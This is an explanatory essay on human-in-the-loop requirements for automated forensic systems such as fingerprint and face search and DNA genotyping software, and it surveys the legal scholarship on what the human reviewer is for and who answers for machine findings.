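# Human-in-the-loop requirements for automated forensic systems and the accountability reasons for them

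## Automated forensic systems and where people stand in them

An automated forensic system is software or a machine that produces a search result, comparison, measurement, score or written finding for use in an investigation or trial. Police forces and laboratories use such systems to search databases of fingerprints and faces, interpret DNA, locate gunfire and, more recently, summarise case files. A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must review, decide, sign or testify before an automated output may be used for a given purpose, such as making an arrest based on a face search or presenting a DNA statistic to a jury. The usual reasons are that a person may catch the machine's errors and that the accused should have someone to question.

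Human-in-the-loop rules were hardly needed while software only helped experts do what they already did. *Black Boxes and Due Process* (Krane and Adams, 2016) describes two older uses of software, displaying data and calculating statistics, which mainly sped up the expert's own work. It contrasts these with a newer class of program, built for evidence that people cannot interpret by conventional means. Such a program can return a definite answer where a laboratory scientist would have written "inconclusive". Its results are harder to review because an analyst can check a sum by redoing it, but cannot redo by hand an interpretation that was beyond human analysts in the first place.

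### From the street to the courtroom

Suppose someone fires a pistol in a city street at night, drops it and runs. The pistol would then take an ordinary route through the police and the laboratory.

Software may be in use before investigators collect any evidence. Acoustic gunshot detection uses microphones and other sensors, some of them always listening, to detect, record and locate gunfire and alert the police, according to *Gunshot Detection*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Afroze (2026), in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, reports that prosecutors have used the output of one such product, ShotSpotter, despite documented false alarms and concerns about recalibration at the request of police clients. Chicago dropped ShotSpotter more than two years ago and is still revising its plan to test gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *City making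 changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026). In these systems, the program first classifies a sound as gunfire. A person can listen to the recording before officers set off or after they arrive, but only a check before they set off can prevent a dispatch. Officers and scene examiners still collect physical evidence themselves, choosing what to photograph, lift and swab, so programs can analyze only the marks they collect.

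The laboratory recovers a latent print, a fingerprint left by touch, from the pistol. *Forensic Algorithms II* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the search that follows. An analyst photographs or scans the print, and either the analyst or the program marks its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares the types and positions of these points with those in a database of known prints, scores the similarities and returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches. Face search works in much the same way. The program converts a face in an image, such as one from a shop camera, into a mathematical template, compares it with stored templates and returns a list, typically of 20 to 100 faces. Either search can return no candidates, and a fingerprint search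 can do so even when the right person is in the database.

Both searches only produce candidates. A human analyst compares them with the print or image and makes the final decision. American fingerprint examiners follow a procedure called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation, verification), and *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes it as the foundation of face comparison too. The examiner looks for features that agree in appearance and position, and for differences that distortion cannot explain. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* emphasises that this leaves examiners much discretion, because they have few standardised criteria.

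As search algorithms improve, the prints they retrieve resemble the questioned print more closely, as *Beyond minutiae* points out, which can make the comparison harder. Some will be close non-matches, very similar prints from different people, which raise the risk of a false identification. An examiner who relies too much on the program's ranking shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment that found this bias in fingerprint examiners. An examiner's presence also does not guarantee a correct answer. GAO cites a Justice Department review that attributed the misidentification of Brandon Mayfield from latent prints to human error.

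Some laboratories also use software for the comparison itself. At the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a program compares a face image from a camera with one of a known person and produces a similarity score. Experts interpret the score and consider in each case whether they can use the program, according to *automatic face comparison*, an entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register.

The swab from the pistol's grip holds DNA from several people, so it needs statistical evaluation. Laboratory instruments turn the sample into a chart of peaks, each representing DNA fragments of a certain length. Before any statistical program runs, the analyst must judge which peaks are real and how many people contributed. *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* stresses that the true number of contributors is always unknown. The interpretation depends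 on that judgment and on an earlier one about whether the sample is suitable at all, according to *Variation in Assessments of Suitability and Number of Contributors for DNA Mixtures* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2023). Probabilistic genotyping software, such as STRmix or TrueAllele, then simulates many combinations of contributors and computes a likelihood ratio. *When algorithms testify* describes the process as not fully automatic, since the analyst oversees the important decisions and an expert decides how to present the result. People therefore make decisions before and after the calculation but not during it, and a wrong count of contributors can affect the likelihood ratio without being visible in it.

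The programs also differ in how much a person could explain about them. GAO told Congress in 2024 that face recognition uses AI, while probabilistic genotyping uses mathematical models. The most accurate face recognition programs use neural networks, which may not rely on any feature an examiner could name, such as the distance between the eyes.

Language models, programs that generate text, are used mainly to write up results. Afroze lists case summaries, digital forensic reports and the analysis of suspect interviews among their uses. A draft is harder to check than a score because it can run to pages, omit a test that found nothing, and differ between runs on the same case file. The reviewer has to go back to the file, because they can't spot an omission from a fluent draft alone. Some choices of wording are the scientist's to make in any case. European guidelines require a number for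 the strength of the findings, while the British regulator's code allows words in appropriate circumstances, according to *Current state*, a review of how scientists assess DNA transfer.

At trial, a person must testify to the result and explain how the laboratory validated the program, roughly how it works, and how much the conclusion depends on it.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under a stated alternative:

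LR = P(evidence | hypothesis 1) ÷ P(evidence | hypothesis 2)

For the pistol, hypothesis 1 might be that the suspect contributed to the DNA on the grip, and hypothesis 2 that an unknown, unrelated person did instead. A ratio above 1 supports hypothesis 1, and a ratio below 1 supports hypothesis 2. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* notes that ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic science, treats this as the logically correct way to evaluate findings.

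*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) gives a simple example. In a city of two million people, a witness sees a thief with red hair and brown eyes, a description that fits 200 residents. The police charge one of them. If he is the thief, he is certain to fit the description, assuming the witness saw correctly. If he is not, the chance that he would fit it anyway is about 200 in two million, or 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10,000. Yet with no other evidence, he is one of 200 people who fit, so the probability that he is the thief is 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

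The link between the two figures is Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Prior odds are the odds before this evidence is considered, here about 1 to 2 million. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 10,000 gives odds of about 1 to 200. Usually the expert supplies the ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds from everything else in the case. Anyone who takes 10,000 as the odds that the man is the thief implicitly assumes that the prior odds were even. Cuellar identifies this as the form the prosecutor's fallacy takes when experts report likelihood ratios.

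A high likelihood ratio does not establish guilt, because the hypotheses about the pistol concern only whose DNA is on it. A man whose DNA is certainly there may have handled it a week before the shooting. A low ratio does not clear anyone either. GAO notes that a true contributor can receive one if the sample is degraded or very small.

The ratio also depends on choices that somebody made. In a second example, adapted from a real murder case, Cuellar obtains a ratio of 101 for a zipper pull found in a defendant's yard, but only by guessing that the state held 500 million zipper pulls of other kinds. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that experts who report a ratio should show the range of values that other reasonable models would give. Putting the ratio into words adds one more judgment. On the European scale that Cuellar cites, 50 counts as "moderate" support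 and 5,000 as "strong". Yet most examiners chose "strong support" for one pair of face images whose calculated ratio was about 27, according to *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*

### Levels of algorithm use

*Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) sets out six levels for how much an algorithm contributes to a forensic conclusion. Swofford and Champod modeled the levels on the car industry's scale for automated driving, with fingerprints and similar pattern evidence in mind.

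| Level | Person | Algorithm | If the two conflict | Basis of the reported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No algorithm | Forms an opinion | None | Does not arise | Expert opinion |
| 1. Assistance | Forms an opinion first | Optional check afterwards | Expert's discretion | Expert opinion |
| 2. Quality control | Forms an opinion first | Required check afterwards | Written procedure | Expert opinion, supported by the algorithm |
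| 3. Informed evaluation | Forms an opinion after seeing the output | Runs before the opinion | Written procedure | Algorithm's output, supported by the expert |
| 4. Dominated evaluation | Oversees correct use | Produces the conclusion | Written procedure | Algorithm's output |
| 5. Algorithm only | None | Produces the conclusion | Does not arise | Algorithm's output |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the examiner commits to an opinion before seeing the number, so agreement between the two is some evidence for the opinion. At Level 3, the examiner sees the number first and can use it, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the examiner would have formed the same opinion without it. Swofford and Champod worry less about automation bias than about examiners disregarding the algorithm. They cite research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err, even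 when it outperformed them, and they criticize Level 1 because it doesn't prevent an examiner from dismissing an unwelcome result.

In 2021 they placed most forensic disciplines other than DNA at Level 0. They advised fingerprint laboratories to begin with a short trial at Level 1 and aim for Level 2 or 3. They considered Level 5 practical only for high-quality prints, such as two full sets taken under controlled conditions. *First impressions matter* points out that, to make progress, examiners need a good statistical model as well as an interface and a workflow built around it.

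The scale covers who evaluates the evidence but not who selected it. A laboratory that finds its suspect through AFIS can still be rated Level 0, even though the program has already filtered out almost everyone in the database. Probabilistic genotyping is also hard to place on the scale. For a complex mixture, the program's output is the sole basis of the information, which suggests Level 4, but an analyst who sets the number of contributors does more than oversee the program's correct use.

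### Evaluating a single result

A laboratory can settle on a level and still not know whether to believe a particular output. To help with this, Timothy Bollé, Eoghan Casey and Maëlig Jacquet proposed three levels of evaluation, which Bollé summarises in *Evaluating Results from Automated Systems in Forensic Science*. Performance evaluation tests whether the system suits the question and the data. For the shop camera, that means finding out whether anyone has tested the program on images as dark and oblique as this one. Understandability evaluation checks whether the user understands the output. An investigator should know that the top candidate is the most similar face in the database and may still be unconnected to the case. Forensic evaluation is the reasoning from output to conclusion, with the assumptions written down and the favoured explanation compared with rivals, such as a lookalike.

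A result that passes one of these evaluations may still fail another. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensic Evidence And Artifacts* takes an example from the three researchers' paper: a face system may be good at showing that a frame contains a person but unable to establish who it is. Bollé's main complaint is that the whole burden of evaluation now falls on users, who may lack the expertise and so evaluate badly or not at all. He wants the software to lead them through the steps. That would make omissions rarer, though users can also click through prompts without thinking. In *Use of Automated Systems for Rapid Decisions*, Spichiger and Bollé accept that expert review of the output is ideal but not always possible when a decision cannot wait, and a gunshot alert is an obvious case.

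### Deciding, monitoring and signing

A decision can be automated even when a person takes part in the process. *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* classifies a decision as automated if the algorithm determines the final choice. A fingerprint examiner who can reject every candidate on the list makes the decision. A Level 4 supervisor monitors, because the program's conclusion stands unless the supervisor intervenes. A manager who approves fifty machine-drafted reports in an afternoon without opening a case file only signs them. This is nominal review, which is documented but has no real chance of changing the result. Job titles do not reliably show which role a person has, since the same DNA analyst may decide how many people contributed to a sample, monitor the program's run and then sign a report that someone else's software drafted.

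### The legal vocabulary

Answerability is a person's duty to give reasons for a statement or decision and to face challenges to it. Accountability means being subject to questions, judgment and consequences before a forum such as a court or regulator. Liability is legal responsibility to pay, be punished or be disciplined for harm. Suppose that the analyst in the pistol case told the program to assume three contributors when there were four, and that the suspect spent months in custody because of the resulting ratio. The analyst is answerable and must explain in court why three seemed right. The laboratory is accountable to its regulator, which can demand the records, find the practice unsound and suspend it. The laboratory is liable if a court orders it to compensate the suspect. Answerability and liability can occur separately, since an analyst may answer every question well and owe nothing,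 and an insurer may pay in full even if nobody has explained the error.

Expert witnesses give opinions based on specialised knowledge, whereas ordinary witnesses mostly have to keep to what they saw or heard. In American federal courts, the judge first decides whether the expert's method is reliable under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, considering testing, peer review, error rates and acceptance among scientists. Expertise in one subject does not imply expertise in another. The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence* warns that a properly qualified fingerprint expert may not know even basic statistics, which matters when the expert has to present a likelihood ratio.

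Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because nobody can question the person who made it. A laboratory report can be hearsay if its author does not testify. A machine's raw printout is harder to classify, because the American federal rule covers only assertions made by people.

In cross-examination, the opposing side questions a witness to test what the witness observed and did, and whether they had a motive to slant their account. In the United States, the confrontation right entitles an accused person to face and cross-examine the witnesses against them, and courts have had to work out what that requires when the evidence comes from DNA software. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) observes that nobody can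 cross-examine a machine-learning model. A sponsoring witness, who presents the machine's output in court, can answer questions about it, but only from their own knowledge of the program and the case.

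## Choosing the purpose of the human role

Whether a person in the loop satisfies a human-in-the-loop requirement depends on what the requirement is for. The witness who explains a DNA statistic to a jury is in the loop but usually cannot change the statistic. The officer who receives a gunshot alert is also in the loop and can ignore the alert, but may never testify about it.

A rule might require a qualified examiner to review every face-search result before an arrest. If the aim is to prevent wrongful arrests, the examiner must be able to reject the top candidate. If the aim is to give the arrested person an explanation, the examiner must understand how the program chose that person but doesn't need the power to reject the result. If the legislature wanted the police to search faces less often, a slow review helps. The rule's wording fits all three aims, so a police department cannot tell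 from it how much time to allow, and a judge cannot tell whether a thirty-second look was enough.

Policymakers rarely say what they want the human to do, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of American and European rules. The three law professors want legislators to specify the role, or at least to require whoever builds or uses the system to specify it. They draw the same distinction between the powers needed to correct a result and those needed to explain it, and add that someone who is there only to take the blame may need no powers.

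### Nine roles and their forensic counterparts

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, several of which one person may fill at once. Only some of them aim at better results.

Corrective roles cover three kinds of correction: error, situational and bias. An examiner corrects an error by rejecting the top fingerprint candidate when it differs from the print on the pistol in a way that distortion can't explain. Situational correction is needed when the output is sound in general but wrong for the case at hand. For example, the likelihood ratio for the DNA on the pistol compares the suspect with an unrelated stranger, but the analyst may learn that the suspect's brother also handled the gun. Brothers share much of their DNA, so the ratio would overstate the case against the suspect. Bias is harder to correct one case at a time. Face recognition has been less accurate for Black women than for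 White men, but an examiner with a single search result cannot see that pattern.

Some errors are impossible for a reviewer to detect. In *Human–Robot Interactions and Procedural Law*, Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) describe how Danish courts relied on phone records to place people at certain locations. In 2019 it emerged that the data were flawed, partly because some phone companies had changed their processing without the police knowing. The authorities ordered a review of more than 10,000 cases, and several people were released from prison. A detective who carefully checked one printout would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

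In a resilience role, a person takes over from the system or stops it when it fails. For example, a laboratory manager might suspend a DNA program after a coding fault is found, or an examiner might search prints by hand during an outage. The manual search is possible only if someone in the laboratory still knows how to do it.

An analyst fills the justificatory role by giving reasons for a result in a report or in court. An analyst who cannot see how the program reached the result can only rationalize it afterward. The dignitary role is more contested. On the strong view, a human's presence itself shows respect. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker view more palatable, in which the person matters because of what they do, such as hearing a suspect's account before relying on a face match.

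Accountability roles give the public someone to hold responsible. Holding that person responsible is fair if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Otherwise they are a "liability sponge", a term the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang use for someone who absorbs blame for a system that others designed, bought and deployed.

A stand-in is there only to show that somebody has done something about automation, so nominal review is enough. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins. A person in a friction role slows the system down. For example, the police can run fewer face searches if an officer must approve each one. A "warm body" role exists to preserve a person's job. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale defends this aim because work matters to self-worth and to communities. A detective who uploads a photograph and passes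 on the candidate list has an interface role and may not take part in the decision.

The human's roles of correcting the software and answering for the decision can conflict. American states require doctors to consult a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker insists that the doctor still decides, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Being answerable in this way makes the doctor less likely to correct the program's mistakes. The same would happen in a fingerprint unit that disciplined examiners for overruling the software but never for following it.

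The stated purpose of human review may also differ from the real motive for it. Examiners who fear for their jobs have good reason to call their review error correction, and a legislature that accepts this without question may never consider asking for more accurate software instead.

Sometimes, naming the purpose shows that a human would not serve it. Crootof and colleagues use police face recognition as an example. If the aim is to catch misidentifications, they would have the government buy only systems that meet an accuracy standard, train the reviewers, decide how much independence and job security they have, and give them a way to review the system's performance. But they doubt that a reviewer would help if the worry is how much power face surveillance gives the police.

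### Individual justice

Reuben Binns, who studies automated decisions and data protection, offers individual justice as a reason for human judgment that does not depend on people being more accurate. Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), Binns observes that many arguments for tempering algorithms with human judgment rely on this idea without stating it. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), he traces it to Aristotle's remark that some matters, including human behavior, cannot be settled rightly in general terms.

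Generalizing can fail a person even when the generalization is true. Suppose a program recommends against bail for people who have twice missed court, because most such people miss court again. One man missed both dates because he was in hospital. If the program has no field for hospital stays, it will recommend against bail for him too. Adding the field would help him but not the next person with an unforeseen excuse. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) describes the same gap as a difference in the source of authority, which predictive algorithms draw from facts about populations and courts have traditionally drawn from close evaluation of the individual.

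A person can consider excuses that no one foresaw. According to Binns's 2019 article, a human in the loop can look at information the algorithm does not consider and weigh mitigating circumstances in ways an algorithm could not. Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

The 2019 article describes only an occasional need for individual consideration, which it says the human *may* be able to meet. This is a better argument for referring unusual cases to a person with time to examine them than for requiring a person to sign off on every case. Individual justice is also only one kind of justice, and treating like cases alike is another. Crootof and colleagues warn that if tailoring decisions to individual cases becomes the default, a system can lose its consistency and efficiency, and also its accuracy where the human introduces errors.

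People may not judge each case individually either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees using a few cues could accurately model judges' bail decisions. A judge who relies on a few cues is generalizing, as an algorithm does. But a tree can fit nearly all of a judge's decisions and still miss the few in which the judge noticed something odd, which are the ones that matter to Binns. The study also cites data errors and unusual facts as reasons to let judges override an algorithm.

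Binns's argument concerns decisions about people and applies poorly to forensic findings. The suspect's merits have no bearing on whether the print on the pistol is his. Equally clear prints should get equally firm conclusions, and an examiner who softens one because the suspect has young children has done the job badly. Individual justice belongs to charging, verdict and sentence. The closest equivalent in the laboratory is noticing a fact such as the brother, which is a matter of accuracy. The case for having a person do this would weaken if software could check for relatives as reliably as a good analyst does.

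Another argument for human judges applies even if they notice nothing. A review of *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. This argument, too, concerns the judge and jury and not the DNA analyst, who supplies evidence but doesn't dispense justice.

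### Contesting the machine

An accused person may care more about a chance to prove the machine wrong than about a sympathetic judge. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the American constitutional guarantee that the government will not take a person's life, liberty or property without notice and an opportunity to be heard. Most recent American proposals had focused on regulating whole systems in advance, and Kaminski and Urban want the individual right in addition to such regulation. Each approach can catch mistakes that the other misses. Advance testing may show that a DNA program handles three-person mixtures well, but someone working on the case has to argue that this sample came from four people.

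Kaminski and Urban's right requires somebody to hear the challenge and to have the power to set the result aside, but it leaves open who should make the original decision. A 2020 recommendation by the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organization, would also offer the possibility of a non-automated decision. This may be of no use when a DNA mixture is too complex for analysts to interpret unaided. A later article, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, calls for group rights to contest AI systems. These would suit forensic software because one fault can affect thousands of defendants, few of whom can afford to look for it.

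Results are also harder to contest in court when they come from software. Roth (2024), in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, points out that a programmer can explain a program only in general terms, because the result in a given case comes from the program's operation, not the programmer's thinking. Cross-examination therefore reveals little, and much of the scrutiny has to happen earlier. She proposes four principles for criminal courts.

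One purpose of the human role is to find errors and bias before anyone uses the evidence, and developers and independent testers should do this work. A software expert who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine used in several American states, documented 19,500 errors and believed that nine of them could affect a reading. The court ordered changes to the program but still admitted the readings, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had produced a false reading in that case. An officer giving a breath test could not have found those errors by reviewing the result, however carefully.

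Before trial, Roth would also let the defense run the program with different inputs, take the same training as the police, and see the program's assumptions, training data and earlier results on the same sample. For a fingerprint search, the defense would also see the other candidates on the list. She would not let companies withhold source code as a trade secret where it matters to the case.

Her principle of contestation gives the accused access to experts and gives the defense a say in how software is designed and tested. For systems that nobody fully understands, she suggests that the right might include having a second machine examine the first one's result. A machine can also help the defense, as in her example of a defendant who believes that a human analyst misread a DNA mixture and wants to use TrueAllele to show it.

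Only the last principle requires a human in the loop. Roth asks for a fact-finding process that is competent to assess the evidence and does not fully automate significant decisions about a defendant's liberty. Her main reason is that people can show mercy and correct results that are legal but unjust. She would accept taking some questions of historical fact away from jurors, such as whether a traffic light was red, as long as they still decided whether the driver was reckless. For machine findings, she suggests that a human expert should vouch for the result before it comes into evidence and be potentially liable if its inaccuracies cause injustice. She says the requirement would be useless if the human deferred blindly.

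Testing, access and most ways of contesting results do not require a person to approve each output. A legislature concerned mainly about faulty software would probably achieve more by funding independent testers and defense experts than by requiring a reviewer in every case.

### The case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) doubts that people should have a general right to be judged by a human, but he first considers why they might want one. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. Others fear that machines lack empathy, or that nobody can explain their decisions.

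Huq sorts the possible gains from a human decision into four groups. Decisions might be more accurate across the whole population. The person affected might be able to take part and exchange reasons with the decision-maker. The decision might be better reasoned and more individualized. Society might avoid wider harms, especially shifts in power toward those who run the machines. He concludes that none of these gains supports a general right to a human decision.

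Leaving a decision to humans can reduce accuracy. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices. People found defective pipes at a far lower rate, which left residents with bad pipes worse off.

Participation and reasons are harder to dismiss, but Huq argues that the line between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks. People choose what a program will predict and what data it will learn from, so the dispute is about when humans take part. He also regards human minds as opaque. A fingerprint examiner who is certain of a match, for example, may be unable to explain exactly why. An agency can also give a person a hearing after the machine's decision, as it would under the right Kaminski and Urban propose.

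A human decision-maker does not guarantee individual treatment, because judges also generalize, as the bail study found. If the purpose is to limit police power, having an official approve each face search still leaves the police with the same cameras and database.

Huq argues that governments should not use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where a decision involves ethical judgment. Within those limits, he proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court and which would cover due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a program is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Huq's right is broader, but it also focuses on the quality of the machine rather than the presence of a person.

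Huq and Binns agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both leave moral judgment to people. They disagree about cases like Taylor's. Calibration describes a program's performance over many decisions, and a program with an excellent record can still be wrong about her. She needed someone, or at least some procedure, to reopen her case. The due process component of Huq's right would have to include that, and it is hard to see how it could work without a person involved at some stage.

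### Does Huq's argument reach forensic findings?

Huq confines his argument to state decisions that give people benefits or coerce them. He considers machines that make large numbers of predictions from plentiful past data, which he says excludes many matters that courts now settle by trial. His argument therefore does not cover a murder verdict. It does not cover a forensic finding either, because a finding imposes nothing until somebody acts on it.

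His reasoning nevertheless applies better to some forensic findings than to bail. Whether two photographs show the same person is a question of fact in which mercy plays no part, and laboratories can test a program on thousands of pairs whose answer they know. If the program is more accurate than the examiners, giving examiners the last word may add errors, though experiments are needed to show whether it does in practice.

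Likelihood ratios are more awkward. Roth notes that validation studies can show how often a DNA program wrongly links people to a sample, but not whether a particular ratio is ten times too high. No true value exists to compare it with, because the ratio depends on modeling assumptions. A laboratory can still test the program's ratios as a group. If they are calibrated, then for any number k:

P(LR ≥ k | the person did not contribute) ≤ 1/k

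If a system's likelihood ratios are calibrated, no more than about one non-contributor in 1,000 should receive a ratio of 1,000 or higher. By definition, evidence with a ratio of k or more is at least k times as probable from a contributor as from a non-contributor, and the probability from a contributor cannot exceed 1. A laboratory can check this limit for a ratio of 1,000 with tens of thousands of comparisons, but checking a ratio of a billion the same way would take billions. Calibration is therefore hardest to verify for the very large ratios that are most likely to impress a jury.

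The test samples must also resemble the one in the case. If nobody has tested the program on mixtures as degraded as the one from the pistol, there is no evidence that its ratio is well calibrated. A human reviewer cannot make up for missing tests. Roth would sometimes have the court exclude the result, and exclusion also seems the natural remedy under Huq's right.

Huq's argument therefore applies to the calculation, but much less strongly to the choices around it. Somebody has to decide, from the facts of the case, whether the alternative to the suspect is a stranger or his brother. Somebody also has to decide what to do with the finding. In *Artificial Justice*, a panel discussion by Grimm, Grossman and colleagues, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt distinguishes the evidence needed for a conviction from the lower level needed for suspicion, which can still open the way to intrusive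 investigation. A face match far too weak to convict a man may be enough to get his home searched. Arrests, searches and verdicts are coercive state decisions of the kind Huq wrote about, but they also require judgments about fairness and proportion, which he leaves to people.

Once a drafter has chosen a purpose, the person's powers, time and information follow from it:

| Purpose | Power | Time | Information |
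|---|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Reject or change the result | Enough to repeat the comparison before anyone acts | The original print, image or data, and the program's known faults |
| Fit the result to the case | Change the hypotheses or inputs and rerun the program | Enough to learn the relevant facts | Facts the program lacks, such as a brother with access to the gun |
| Correct bias | Have the program changed or suspended | Regular reviews of many cases | Error rates for different groups |
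| Cope with a failure | Stop the program and use another method | Immediate | Warnings of faults, and practice in the other method |
| Explain the result | None over the result | Preparation before the report or trial | Inputs, assumptions and grounds for the result |
| Do individual justice | Depart from the usual outcome in a charge, verdict or sentence | Enough to hear the person | The person's circumstances and own account |
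| Hear a challenge | Set the result aside or order a new test | Enough for the defense to consult an expert | The program, its settings, earlier runs and test results |
| Take responsibility | Make the final decision | Enough to form an independent judgment | Everything needed to correct errors |
| Slow the system down | Withhold approval | The delay is the purpose | The reason for the search and the limits on it |
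| Link users to the system | None over the result | Enough to enter and report data correctly | How to operate the program and read its output |
| Act as a stand-in or keep a job | None | None | None |

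## Testing the claim that a named person must answer for a statement

Some human-in-the-loop requirements rest on the claim that a named person must answer for any statement the state uses against someone. This claim does not assume that people are more accurate than machines. It would apply even to a DNA program that had never made a mistake, because the accused would still be owed reasons. Frank Pasquale defends a version of the claim, though he had lawyers in mind rather than laboratories.

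### Pasquale's case against replacing lawyers

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) distinguishes complementary automation, such as a search engine that helps a lawyer find cases, from substitutive automation, which is meant to replace the lawyer. He objects to the latter.

Three of his examples already serve consumers. TurboTax saves people time by turning American tax law into a series of questions, but its maker also lobbied against a plan for the government to work out simple tax bills itself. LegalZoom produces wills and company documents from questionnaires. As of 2015, a customer could complete its estate-planning questions without being asked about employer retirement accounts, which often pass outside the will. The company behind DoNotPay, a chatbot for appealing parking tickets, called it a robot lawyer. Its terms disclaimed liability for errors and made users cover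 the company's losses from their use of the service. American lawyers generally cannot limit their liability for malpractice in advance unless a separate lawyer advises the client on the agreement.

The plans he criticizes are more ambitious. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University broke health-privacy rules into parts that a computer can process. One rule requires a clinic to post a notice for patients to read. A program can represent the clinic, the posting and the notice, but the rule leaves open whether the clinic must make sure that anyone reads it. Smart contracts, which carry out their terms automatically, might work for a shipment of sugar that sensors can weigh and test. They would work less well for a shipment of chickens, since two companies once went to court over what "chicken" meant in their contract.

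Pasquale's most telling example is The DAO, an investment fund run by computer code. In 2016 a hacker took millions of dollars from it in a way its code allowed. The organizers then changed the software so investors could recover their money. In Pasquale's view, people had to govern a system meant to run without them, and others could judge their intervention legitimate only because they explained it in ordinary language.

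Pasquale wants explanations to come from people and be addressed to people because he thinks a legal decision is more than a correct prediction. A program may forecast rulings by matching the words in a case file with those in earlier files, but a judge has to decide what the facts and the law mean and give reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal. Pasquale draws on the American "Legal Process" school's account of the rule of law, which requires fair procedure, a reasoned link between existing law and the result in each case, and review by courts. A red-light camera that deducted fines from drivers' bank accounts with no appeal would treat every driver alike without giving any of them a reason.

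Officials may also use a program to avoid answering for a decision. In the abstract of a talk with the same title as his 2019 article, Pasquale (2017) warned that without appeals and intelligible explanations, people might never challenge or even detect unfair algorithmic decisions. He wrote that managers and bureaucrats should not be able to use algorithms to escape accountability. On his account, automation moves personal responsibility from lawyers and judges to programmers, whom the public rarely sees. The 2019 article therefore calls for attributing algorithmic judgments to "particular persons" and making those people explain them.

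The article is about civil practice, and Pasquale accepts automation where little is at stake, such as a chatbot that issues fishing licenses. Much of his argument also depends on the flexibility of legal language. That part applies poorly to a likelihood ratio, because its arithmetic isn't open to interpretation the way the word "chicken" was, though the words an analyst chooses to describe the ratio are. His point about hiding is still a good fit, since a detective who tells a suspect that the computer picked him out is hiding behind the computer as Pasquale's bureaucrat does.

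### A rule that machines disclose who is behind them

In a 2020 book, Pasquale proposed four laws for people who build robots. The fourth, according to the excerpt published as *The New Laws of Robotics*, would require every robot or AI system to show who created, controls and owns it. A face-search result would then name the company that developed the program, the police unit that ran the search and the owner of the system, so a defense lawyer would know whom to ask for test results.

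However, naming a responsible party does not oblige anyone to reply. The rule is also weaker than the 2019 article's position because Pasquale allows the responsible party to be a "person or entity", so a company's name would be enough.

The rule is stricter for systems that change after release. Their creators would have to build in limits that prevent bad outcomes and keep a record of whatever influences the system. Anyone who disabled those limits would become responsible for what followed. If a laboratory's fingerprint program kept learning from new cases, nobody could establish without such a record which version had searched for the print on the pistol, or what had changed it since the laboratory last tested it.

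### The argument applied to forensic findings

Pasquale's article suggests an argument about forensic findings that he does not make himself:

1. A finding used against someone is an assertion.
2. To assert something is to undertake to defend it and to bear the consequences if it is wrong.
3. Software cannot do this.
4. So a person must.

As it stands, the argument undermines itself. If asserting requires an undertaking that software cannot give, then nothing a program prints is an assertion, and the opening premise is false of raw output. Courts use plenty of evidence that nobody asserts, such as a thermometer reading or a dog's alert at the scene of a fire. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, an article on evidence law, describes such an alert as a possible mixture of the dog's own judgment, its training and the handler's signals, conscious or not. A lawyer can question the handler about the training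 and the signals, but the alert is not the handler's statement.

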